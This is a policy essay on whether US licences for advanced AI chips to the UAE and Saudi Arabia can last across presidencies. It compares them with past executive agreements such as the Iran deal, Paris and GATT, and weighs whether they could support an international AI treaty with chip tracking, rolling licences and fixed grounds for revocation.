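In May 2015, before it had seen the final text of the Iran nuclear deal, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The act required the president to send Congress the deal, its annexes and an assessment of how the United States would verify Iran's compliance. During Congress's review, which would last 30 days, or 60 if the deal arrived in late summer, the president could not lift sanctions that Congress had imposed. Congress could make that bar permanent with a joint resolution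 of disapproval, which Obama could veto.

Majorities in both chambers of Congress opposed the Iran nuclear deal but could not block it. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on the disapproval resolution, two fewer than the 60 needed, so it never reached Obama. The House separately voted 269 to 162 against a resolution approving the deal. The deal therefore went ahead without congressional approval, although Congress had passed a law allowing it to review the deal.

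The Act also gave the next president an easy way to attack the deal. Every 90 days, the president was to certify that Iran was complying and that continued sanctions relief was in America's interest. Trump certified this twice in 2017, then refused in October. He left the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the deal's nuclear limits.

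The order of the exchange put Iran at a disadvantage. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium abroad in December 2015 and disabled the core of a reactor before it received most of the sanctions relief in January 2016. That relief depended on waivers that the US president had to renew every few months, so Trump could end it by declining to sign them. A later president could end Humain's access to new chips in much the same way.

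Aircraft orders are an even closer comparison to chips. In December 2016 Boeing signed a contract to sell Iran Air 80 airliners, worth $16.6 billion at list prices. The Treasury had licensed the sale but revoked the license after Trump left the Iran nuclear deal. Boeing had delivered none of the planes, while Airbus, which also needed American permission because its aircraft contain American parts, had delivered three of the 100 ordered from it.

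Boeing is one of the most influential US exporters, but its expected profits were not enough to save the sale to Iran. That should make the Gulf states cautious about relying on Nvidia's lobbying. However, Boeing had many other customers waiting and no factory that depended on Iran. Oracle and Microsoft would have more to lose in Abu Dhabi, where they already have equipment and clients.

### The F-35 sale to the UAE

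One large technology deal with the UAE has already stalled after a change of US president. Shortly after the UAE established relations with Israel, the first Trump administration agreed to sell it 50 F-35 fighter jets, 18 drones and munitions for about $23 billion. The Senate narrowly declined to block the sale in December 2020. The two governments signed the papers for the jets and drones on 20 January 2021, reportedly about an hour before Biden took the oath.

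Biden's administration paused the sale for review within days and said in April that it would go ahead, but it still wanted assurances about how the UAE would use and protect the aircraft. American officials feared, among other things, that Huawei's equipment in the Emirati telephone network could help China learn about the jet. In December 2021 the UAE ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. Later that month it suspended the talks with the US, citing the technical requirements, restrictions on its sovereignty and the cost.

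Biden never cancelled the sale, but his officials asked for conditions that the UAE found too burdensome, and the UAE had another supplier. The chip deals seem most likely to change in the same way, although no supplier could replace Nvidia as easily as France replaced the F-35's maker. The late signing also mattered, because the new administration inherited a contract with no aircraft near delivery and the hardest security questions still open. A similar question is open today because BIS has not defined G42's obligation to "become" a US company.

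### Paris and the cost of coming back

The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice, with each new president reversing the last one's decision. Obama joined in 2016 by executive agreement, without a Senate vote. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. Countries could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal took another year, so the exit came only on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Biden began rejoining on his first day in office, and the United States was back in the agreement on 19 February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later.

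The Paris Agreement's withdrawal delay kept the United States formally in the agreement for most of Trump's first term, but it did not preserve US climate policy. Each country sets its own emissions target under the agreement and faces no penalty for missing it, so Trump could dismantle climate rules at home while the country was still a member. A notice period in a chip deal would give more protection if it required BIS to keep licensing chips until the period ended.

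The Paris Agreement was also easy to rejoin, because a new president only had to send a document to the United Nations and wait 30 days. A data centre that missed four years of chip deliveries could start buying again in 2033, but its customers might have moved elsewhere. For an investor, a deal that stops and restarts each time the presidency changes party may be little better than one that ends.

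### Agreements that new presidents kept

Jimmy Carter concluded the Algiers Accords on 19 January 1981, his last full day in office, to free 52 Americans whom Iran had held for over a year. They were executive agreements that Congress never approved. Iran released the hostages minutes after Ronald Reagan became president, so the United States got what it wanted before the new administration had to do much in return.

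Reagan could have gone back on the Algiers Accords, which the Carter administration had made with Iran under extreme pressure. His administration said it would not have negotiated such a deal, but decided in February 1981 to carry it out. By then the United States had moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets out of its control. The Accords also set up a tribunal in The Hague to decide claims between the two countries and their citizens, and required Iran to set aside money for American claimants. The Supreme Court upheld the main arrangements that July in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*.

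The tribunal gave American companies a reason to want the deal to continue. Some would have preferred to sue in American courts, as Dames & Moore had, but once they had filed in The Hague, ending the Accords would have put their money at risk. The tribunal has awarded American claimants, including these companies, more than $2.5 billion, and was still handling disputes between the two governments four decades later.

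The UAE's civil nuclear agreement lasted for different reasons. The Bush administration signed it on 15 January 2009, five days before leaving office. The Obama administration negotiated a stronger version, which it signed in May and sent to Congress. Congress let the review period pass without blocking it, and the agreement took effect in December 2009 with a term of 30 years. It makes the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel legally binding.

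An agreement signed late in a president's term can therefore survive. The new administration settled the nuclear agreement's most sensitive security condition, put it in the text and adopted the agreement as its own. The F-35 deal never reached that point. Presidents of both parties have since kept the nuclear agreement, and South Korean companies have built four reactors in the UAE with some American technology. Cancelling the agreement would also release the UAE from its promise to the United States on enrichment, which gives the United States a reason to keep it that does not depend on sales.

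The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had perhaps the least promising start of all these agreements. Harry Truman accepted it in 1947 under a law that let him negotiate tariff cuts, and the United States applied it "provisionally" from January 1948. It was supposed to become part of an International Trade Organization, but in 1950 Truman gave up on getting Congress to approve that organization. Several trade laws of the 1950s stated that Congress was neither approving nor disapproving of GATT. Any member could leave on 60 days' notice.

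The provisional General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lasted under ten presidents, from Truman to Bill Clinton, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Exporters came to depend on lower foreign tariffs, which other countries could withdraw if the United States left. Congress renewed the president's power to negotiate further cuts several times, supporting the policy while avoiding a vote on the agreement. GATT also lasted partly because it could survive breaches by presidents, such as the 10 per cent surcharge that Richard Nixon put on most dutiable imports in August 1971 and removed four months later.

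SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons, never took effect. Carter signed it in June 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to postpone its vote. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed", but as president he said he would not undercut its limits as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had a missile submarine dismantled to stay within them. The United States first exceeded a limit in November 1986, almost a year after the treaty would have expired.

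Reagan's restraint makes sense because he kept benefiting from the treaty. Its limits also held back the Soviet Union, which could have loaded more warheads onto its missiles, and each country could check much of the other's compliance by satellite. Before abandoning the limits, his administration accused Moscow of several violations, which Moscow denied.

### What the durable agreements have in common

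| Agreement | Legal form | Delivery | Support in the United States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Nonbinding, with binding supply agreements | Oil every year; reactors late and never finished | Republican opposition; yearly struggle for money | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Nonbinding | Iran acted early; American waivers needed regular renewal | Majorities in both chambers opposed | United States left in 2018 |
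| F-35 sale to the UAE, 2021 | Government sales contract | Aircraft due years later | Senate narrowly declined to block it | Stalled in December 2021 |
| Paris Agreement, 2016 | Executive agreement | Each country carries out its own target | Split by party | Left 2020, rejoined 2021, left 2026 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Signed but unratified treaty | Continuing limits on both sides | Senate never voted | Largely observed until 1986 |
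| Algiers Accords, 1981 | Executive agreement | Hostages and much of the money at once; claims over decades | American claimants gained from it | Still operating |
| UAE nuclear agreement, 2009 | Executive agreement that Congress reviewed | Reactors over about 15 years | Administrations of both parties | In force |
| GATT, 1947 | Executive agreement, applied provisionally | Tariff cuts in repeated rounds | Exporters; Congress renewed negotiating powers | Lasted until 1995 |

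Legal form is a poor predictor of which of these agreements lasted. GATT and the Algiers Accords lasted without a Senate vote, and Reagan observed an unratified treaty for years. But none of the eight is a ratified treaty, so we can't tell from them whether ratification would have saved the deals that failed. Ratification is no guarantee, since the United States withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties after ratifying both.

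Early delivery has also had mixed results. Iran delivered early under the 2015 agreement and still lost its benefits, while early US transfers in 1981 helped secure that year's agreement. A partner is protected when the United States delivers early, or when Americans would lose a continuing benefit if their president withdrew from the agreement.

The clearest difference may be how often a new president had to act to keep a deal going. Bush needed Congress to fund oil each year, Trump had to sign waivers for Iran, and Biden still had to agree on security terms for the F-35. GATT's lower tariffs stayed in place unless someone raised them, and the tribunal in The Hague kept hearing cases. The UAE's nuclear agreement also continues by default, although individual exports under it still need permission.

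The chip deals differ in whether they need further US decisions. Humain needs a new licence whenever its current permission runs out, so its position is close to Iran's. The eight American companies on the UAE's approved list need no further decision, because their approvals do not expire. G42 will be in the same position as those companies only if BIS extends its approval beyond April 2027 without setting another expiry date.

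Eight cases can't establish this as a rule, particularly when they are well-known successes and failures rather than a random sample. Three are clear failures, three are clear successes, and two, Paris and SALT II, had mixed outcomes. A yes-or-no feature assigned by coin toss would separate the six clear cases perfectly about once in 32 tries. Someone who tested 20 unrelated features would have almost an even chance of finding at least one that fit, and the cases differ in far more than 20 ways.

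The labels are also debatable. The Agreed Framework counts as a failure after eight years, while SALT II gets some credit for lasting seven. For a Gulf data centre, eight years of reliable deliveries might be enough to earn back the investment, even if the deal then collapsed.

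## Whether a treaty could be built on revocable chip deals

Eight years of steady deliveries might satisfy an investor in a Gulf data centre, but an AI treaty would have to offer its members chips for as long as it wanted them to follow its rules. Researchers have proposed several treaties in which countries accept limits on their AI work or inspections of it in return for chips or other AI resources. The Gulf deals look like a natural place to start because they already exchange chips for promises about security.

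### What a treaty would need from chip access

These proposals usually follow a nuclear precedent. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, Dwight Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies do something similar with AI. They would regulate the most advanced AI systems at home, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and stop non-members from undercutting the rules. Their leverage would come largely from the chip supply chain, since a country that refused the rules could not easily buy comparable hardware elsewhere.

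*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) turns this idea into a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that had not been found to comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. This would bind the US as well as its buyers, because Washington would have to refuse such exports to a friendly country that failed its inspections, even if that country had invested heavily in the US.

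Both sides could have reasons to want such an exchange. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that sharing AI resources could attract countries not at the forefront of AI. It also cites research suggesting that leading countries might agree to share to gain a larger part of the world market. David Sacks has made a similar argument for the Gulf deals.

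Chips can work as an inducement to join a treaty only if the supply lasts. A member would permanently give up something, such as its freedom to train any model it liked, and would want each new generation of chips in return. Members that behave alike also need similar terms, or a country that accepted strict inspections would regret it when its neighbour got the same chips without them. A member should lose access only if it breaks the treaty's rules. If it could also lose access over an unrelated dispute, such as one about oil prices, it would have less reason to comply.

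The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, normally requires buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This broke the link between a country's conduct and its access to nuclear exports, and countries that had given up the option of nuclear weapons could fairly ask what they had got in return. None of them left the treaty over the exemption, so a treaty can survive some unequal treatment, but the exemption made membership look less valuable.

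The chip deals fall well short of these requirements. BIS can end supply for almost any reason, and the UAE now has much freer access to chips than Saudi Arabia, without any published finding that its companies protect them better. The case for building a treaty on the deals therefore depends on what would remain after they end.

### Data centres and security practices

Buildings, trained staff and working routines can outlast the agreement that produced them. The UAE Embassy says the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, but doesn't say how many. G42 has announced a plan to monitor the chips it runs.

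G42 says the chips will operate in a "Regulated Technology Environment", with screened staff, restricted access and continuous logging. Another system, the "Common Operating Picture", is meant to confirm where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track activity on its clusters down to individual tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. It offers the arrangement as a "replicable blueprint" for other countries.

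A treaty would need many of the same things as the chip deals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends that governments prepare by finding out where the world's AI chips are, starting to track them and sharing the locations of large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners would record their chips and where they keep them. If Gulf operators had already kept such records for years, treaty inspectors could build on them.

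Atoms for Peace provides a precedent, because its bilateral deals helped prepare the way for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). From 1955 the United States signed nuclear cooperation agreements with individual countries, under which American officials had the right to inspect what the United States supplied. In 1963 it began handing those inspections over to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), starting with Japan. When the NPT took effect in 1970, a number of American partners were already used to international inspectors.

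In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both peacefully but did not have to accept international inspections. In 1974 it used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. The suppliers could still stop further help but could not take back the plutonium.

G42's promises are more detailed than India's were, but they are not firmly binding either. The company has announced what it "intends" to build, and the embassy describes the Common Operating Picture as a pilot. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called it "a voluntary framework". No published rule would stop G42 from switching it off.

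The system would also cover less than a safety treaty would need to. Export officials want to know whether a forbidden customer is using the chips, but treaty inspectors would need to know what a permitted customer is training and how capable the resulting model might be. An American company could train a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi without breaking any of the access rules that G42 describes.

Secrecy is another problem. The IAEA could take over American inspections because it knew what the governments had agreed. The full Emirati commitments are unpublished, so an international agency could not simply adopt them, and other countries cannot tell whether they would get the same terms.

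The deals may make a treaty harder to enforce. The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence recommends keeping advanced AI hardware within a small group of countries, and a 5GW campus in Abu Dhabi adds another large site to monitor. Supporters of the deals can reply that a few large sites are easier to inspect than scattered chips, and that a Gulf state without American chips might buy from Huawei instead, if Huawei could supply enough.

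The sites and the staff would probably be useful to a treaty. The security practices would be too if G42 builds what it has announced, opens it to inspectors and extends it to large training runs.

### Whether the deals create support for a treaty

The deals give officials and companies a reason to care about future chip supplies, so they might support a treaty that made those supplies more secure. Emirati officials have built a policy around American technology, and Microsoft and Oracle have customers to serve from the Gulf. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, complained that access to advanced chips lacked long-term certainty and urged the United States to treat its framework with the UAE as "a multilateral imperative".

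But they want chips, and a treaty might restrict how they can use them. A cloud company that would welcome a permanent export approval could still oppose inspections of its customers' training runs. The deals create allies who want a secure chip supply, and treaty supporters would have to persuade them to accept the restrictions too.

Governments also learn from the deals to bargain over what they give in return for chips. In October 2025, Emirati investment plans won licences for American companies while G42 was still waiting for more of its own, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The article cites a person familiar with G42's position who described its security measures as "gold-standard". If that description was accurate, good security was not enough to win G42 the additional licences.

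The Commerce Department then considered extending this approach to the rest of the world. A draft regulation would have required American permission for nearly all AI chip exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that for orders of 200,000 chips or more, foreign governments might have to promise investment in American AI data centres or give security assurances. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported that orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would be approved more quickly, while medium-sized orders would need prior authorisation and might face inspections. It quoted the department as saying that officials were discussing "formalizing" the approach of its Middle East agreements.

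The draft soon disappeared from the government's list of pending rules, and an American official said it had never got beyond an early stage, according to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. It still gave other governments reason to think that money might be one of the conditions for a large order. If a treaty worked that way, a rich country could pay for access while a poorer one that followed every rule still could not get enough chips. Governments would also have a reason to wait for better terms. Saudi Arabia saw the UAE gain licence-free access without announcing a larger investment pledge, so it may not want to accept new inspections in return for today's terms.

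Supporters of a treaty can answer that every treaty involves bargaining, and that countries got nuclear technology in return for giving up the option of nuclear weapons. What matters is that all members give the same kind of thing in return. A treaty could offer chips only in exchange for security and safety measures, and leave investment to separate agreements that do not affect access. Nothing about chips prevents this, but a president would have to stop using export approvals to attract investment, and Trump has given no sign of wanting to.

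### What the United States would have left to offer

Partners that already screen customers and keep records might lose little by joining a treaty, since its inspections would add only modestly to what they do now. But they might have little incentive to join. Washington can't offer the UAE chips that are already running in Abu Dhabi, and it has little reason to expect new concessions in exchange for future chips that G42 can already import freely.

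A partner gains from joining the treaty only if chip access under it, minus the burden of the treaty's extra duties, is worth more than the deal it already has. Each improvement to the present deal therefore raises what the treaty must offer.

In the earlier model of a partner's decision, the partner gains 10 a year from its chips, pays 4 for compliance and has a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose the treaty provides no extra chips and raises compliance costs to 5, but lowers the yearly risk of cancellation to 4 per cent. V₁ is then 5 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about 57.

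| Yearly risk under the present deal | Value of the present deal | Value under the treaty | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 29.7 | 56.8 | 27.1 |
| 10% | 41.4 | 56.8 | 15.4 |
| 4% | 68.2 | 56.8 | −11.4 |

A partner with an insecure deal gains a lot from joining a treaty, even though it gets no more chips. Once the risk of losing access under its present deal falls below about 6 per cent, it does better by staying out. A treaty can therefore attract countries that already have chips by offering more durable access, but only if Washington has not already given them that. The Gulf states want secure access as soon as possible, while a US administration that hoped for a treaty would have reason to save the most secure access for treaty members.

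This also partly answers the objection about chips already delivered. Each new generation of Nvidia chips gives the United States something more to offer, particularly to Humain, which needs a licence for each large purchase. The United States has less to offer G42 while the July 2026 rule lasts, and less still to the eight American companies whose approvals have no expiry date.

But the treaty has to reduce the risk enough to offset the extra compliance. If the partner in the example faces a 16 per cent risk now, the treaty must bring it below about 12.5 per cent. Since presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, a partner could reasonably doubt that ratification alone would lower the risk that far. Washington could instead threaten to cut off any partner that refused to join. That might get partners to sign, but it would also confirm that chip access depends on what the current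 president wants.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The State Department has already begun to bring chip partners into a larger group through Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains that it launched in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology think tank, counts seven original signatories of the initiative's declaration and 25 by August 2026. The UAE signed in January, Qatar also joined, and the European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, according to the Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

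The *Pax Silica Declaration* comes closest to a chip commitment where it says the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. It does not define a trusted partner, set a quantity or list the security measures required for access. It has no procedure for breaches, disputes or withdrawal. Most of its sentences begin with phrases such as "We believe" and "We encourage", and the word "shall" does not appear. The declaration does not state its legal status, but it reads as nonbinding.

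Signing also seems to cost little. Howell (2026) reports in *Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage* that when a member of the British Parliament asked whether the government would fund Pax Silica, the Foreign Office replied that it had signed the declaration but that "no financial contribution has been made". The low cost helps a group grow quickly, but it also means that other members can infer little from a signature about whether a government would accept inspections.

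In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunities. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) called the wider framework a "new treaty", which overstates its legal force. The 35 countries agreed to expand access to computing power and to explore exporting AI technology together. They also committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Many of them would have to change their policies to join a treaty that limited dangerous AI development.

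The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 goes somewhat further. Ten countries signed it, including the UAE and Qatar but not Saudi Arabia. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and five proposed working groups, including one on security and resilience. The State Department said the declaration gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

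That path has few details so far, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration doesn't settle how it will be implemented. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also proposed up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo cryptographically, starting in Panama, but by mid-November the outlet had not confirmed that anyone had received the money. Such a system might one day help to trace chips.

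Pax Silica has therefore not turned the Gulf deals into shared commitments. The UAE's access still comes from a US regulation that applies only to the UAE, and BIS could withdraw it without consulting the other signatories. An article on the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* page describes trust as built "transaction by transaction", which also fairly describes how the chips have moved.

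The initiative could still be useful for a later treaty. Its security working group could turn G42's proposed monitoring into a published standard, test it in several countries and let other members examine the results. Officials who had worked together for a few years would also find it easier to negotiate a binding agreement.

China is the largest gap, because a treaty on the most dangerous AI systems would need the country that develops the strongest models outside the United States, and Pax Silica is partly a response to Chinese control of supply chains. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle". Four days after the signing, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration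 toward Peace* (2026) covers UN reform, oil supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, but not AI. A chip treaty among American partners could stop companies from moving risky work to the Gulf, but it could not by itself restrain the two leading AI powers.

### The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934

Congress once helped turn bilateral bargains into a lasting international system. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 allowed Franklin Roosevelt to negotiate agreements that cut American tariffs by up to half in return for cuts abroad, without bringing each one back to Congress for a vote.

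The Act limited this power, which expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Officials had to give public notice before concluding an agreement so that affected businesses could comment. Tariff cuts agreed with one country generally applied to imports from all countries, though the president could deny them to a country that discriminated against American trade. An agreement could bind the two governments for at most three years, after which either had to be free to end it on no more than six months' notice.

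By 1945 the United States had trade agreements with 27 countries under the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934. Negotiators then used many of the same clauses in GATT, which lasted for decades without a Senate vote. Most Republicans had opposed the Act when it passed, but in 1953 a Republican Congress renewed it for Dwight Eisenhower. Congress extended it eleven times before replacing it in 1962.

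A chip law could authorise the president to sign agreements for five years with any country that met certain conditions, such as location checks, customer reports and inspections. All of these countries would be eligible for the same access. Congress would debate the conditions once, and BIS could then license new chips quickly under each agreement. If enough countries joined, negotiators could combine the agreements into a treaty, much as they did with tariffs.

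Roosevelt needed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 to make his tariff deals because the Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs. Trump already has the power to license chips, so a similar law would mostly restrict him. A president might accept it in exchange for protection from a hostile Congress, which could otherwise use spending bills to block the deals one year at a time. Members of Congress who distrust the Gulf deals might also accept it, because they would get published conditions and an expiry date for the authority.

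A law that lets a president make agreements does not stop a president from ending them. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president withdraw tariff cuts at any time. The cuts lasted, as GATT did, because American exporters stood to lose if other countries retaliated. A Gulf state has less to withhold from American voters than a large trading partner does, so a law authorizing chip deals would need its own limits on revocation.

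### Other ways to make access last

Publishing standard terms would not require Congress. The AI Diffusion Rule was an early attempt at general terms, but its basic quotas depended mainly on a country's relations with Washington. A treaty would have to base access more on conduct. The July 2026 rule comes a little closer to that, because BIS will judge new commercial applicants in the UAE partly on their "compliance capabilities and track record", according to the Federal Register notice. Morgan Lewis expects BIS to use the rule as a template for other partners, though the firm also calls it a "bespoke model".

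BIS could go further by publishing a checklist and approving any eligible company that met it. Humain could then see what it had to do to get G42's terms, and Congress could see when BIS made an exception. The government would lose much of its freedom to reward a wartime ally or ask a rich buyer for more. The government might also insist on quantity limits. CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, supports Gulf data centres but wants safeguards to stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. BIS could set such limits with a common formula, perhaps based on how much computing power a country already has, instead of deciding each quota in private.

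Staged delivery protects the supplier from handing over all the chips at once, but it leaves the buyer at risk of being refused later shipments. A rolling licence could protect both. Each year BIS would review the buyer's conduct and approve the shipment due three years later, so the buyer would always have approval for the next three years of shipments.

In the invented example above, a new president who refused every licence halved a site's chip-years over a four-year term. If three shipments had already been approved, the site would keep 95 per cent of its chip-years. The new president could still end the relationship, but the partner would have time to find other customers or suppliers. However, Washington would have to keep supplying a partner it no longer liked for three years, including with chip generations whose abilities nobody knew when BIS approved them.

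The rolling licence would be worth little if BIS could revoke it for any reason, so it would need fixed grounds for revocation. BIS could stop shipments at once if a breach were proven, but a president who only wanted a new policy would have to let the approved shipments go ahead. A treaty could have an international agency establish the facts about an alleged breach.

Washington would almost certainly demand an exception for national security. GATT has one that lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. Governments seldom relied on it openly for several decades, partly because each feared that others would copy them. Nearly every dispute over AI chips concerns security, so a similarly broad exception could leave the rule with little effect. A duty to share the evidence would limit the damage but would not prevent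 a determined president from using the exception.

The penalty for a breach also depends on other suppliers. The 2025 paper on verification considers a shared list of countries to which AI chip exports would in effect need a licence from an international authority, but warns that this arrangement seems hard to protect against a country that later decides to break it. If one member expelled a buyer and another sold it chips, the buyer would lose little. Nvidia's lead makes this less likely today, but that lead may not last as long as a treaty.

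Compensation would leave the president free to change policy but make the government pay for doing so. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), federal regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to banks that took over failing savings institutions, and Congress later banned that treatment. The Supreme Court did not restore it, but held the government liable for breaking its contracts. Congress could allow similar contracts for chips and let partners sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A permanent federal fund usually pays such judgments, so the partner would not have to wait for Congress to approve the money.

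Few members of Congress would agree to compensation that covered a site's whole cost, which is $30 billion for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. A payment for unfinished construction and chips on order would be easier to defend and could shrink as the site earned back its cost. But politicians who already consider the Gulf deals too generous would still object to paying a foreign company for chips it did not receive.

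| Remedy | What it protects | Flexibility Washington gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance authority on the 1934 model | Support in Congress and common conditions | Freedom to negotiate outside those conditions | Does not stop a president from ending access unless Congress adds limits |
| Published standard terms | Equal treatment | Separate prices and favours for each partner | BIS can change its own terms overnight |
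| Rolling licences for staged delivery | Several years of future supply | The ability to cut off a disliked partner at once | Worth little if BIS can revoke the licences freely |
| Fixed grounds for revocation | Access for partners that follow the rules | Revocation for other foreign policy reasons | A broad security exception could undo it |
| Compensation | Part of the partner's investment | Free changes of policy | Hard to get through Congress, and it does not supply chips |

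A rolling licence with fixed grounds for revocation would protect a partner's chip supply best, but neither the rolling term nor the fixed grounds would be reliable unless Congress limited BIS's powers by law. Standard terms are weaker but could be in place much sooner. BIS has to decide what to do about G42's approval by 6 April 2027, and it could use that decision to publish conditions that Humain and other buyers could also meet. Treaty negotiators would then have a tested set of terms to work from, though a later president could still change them.
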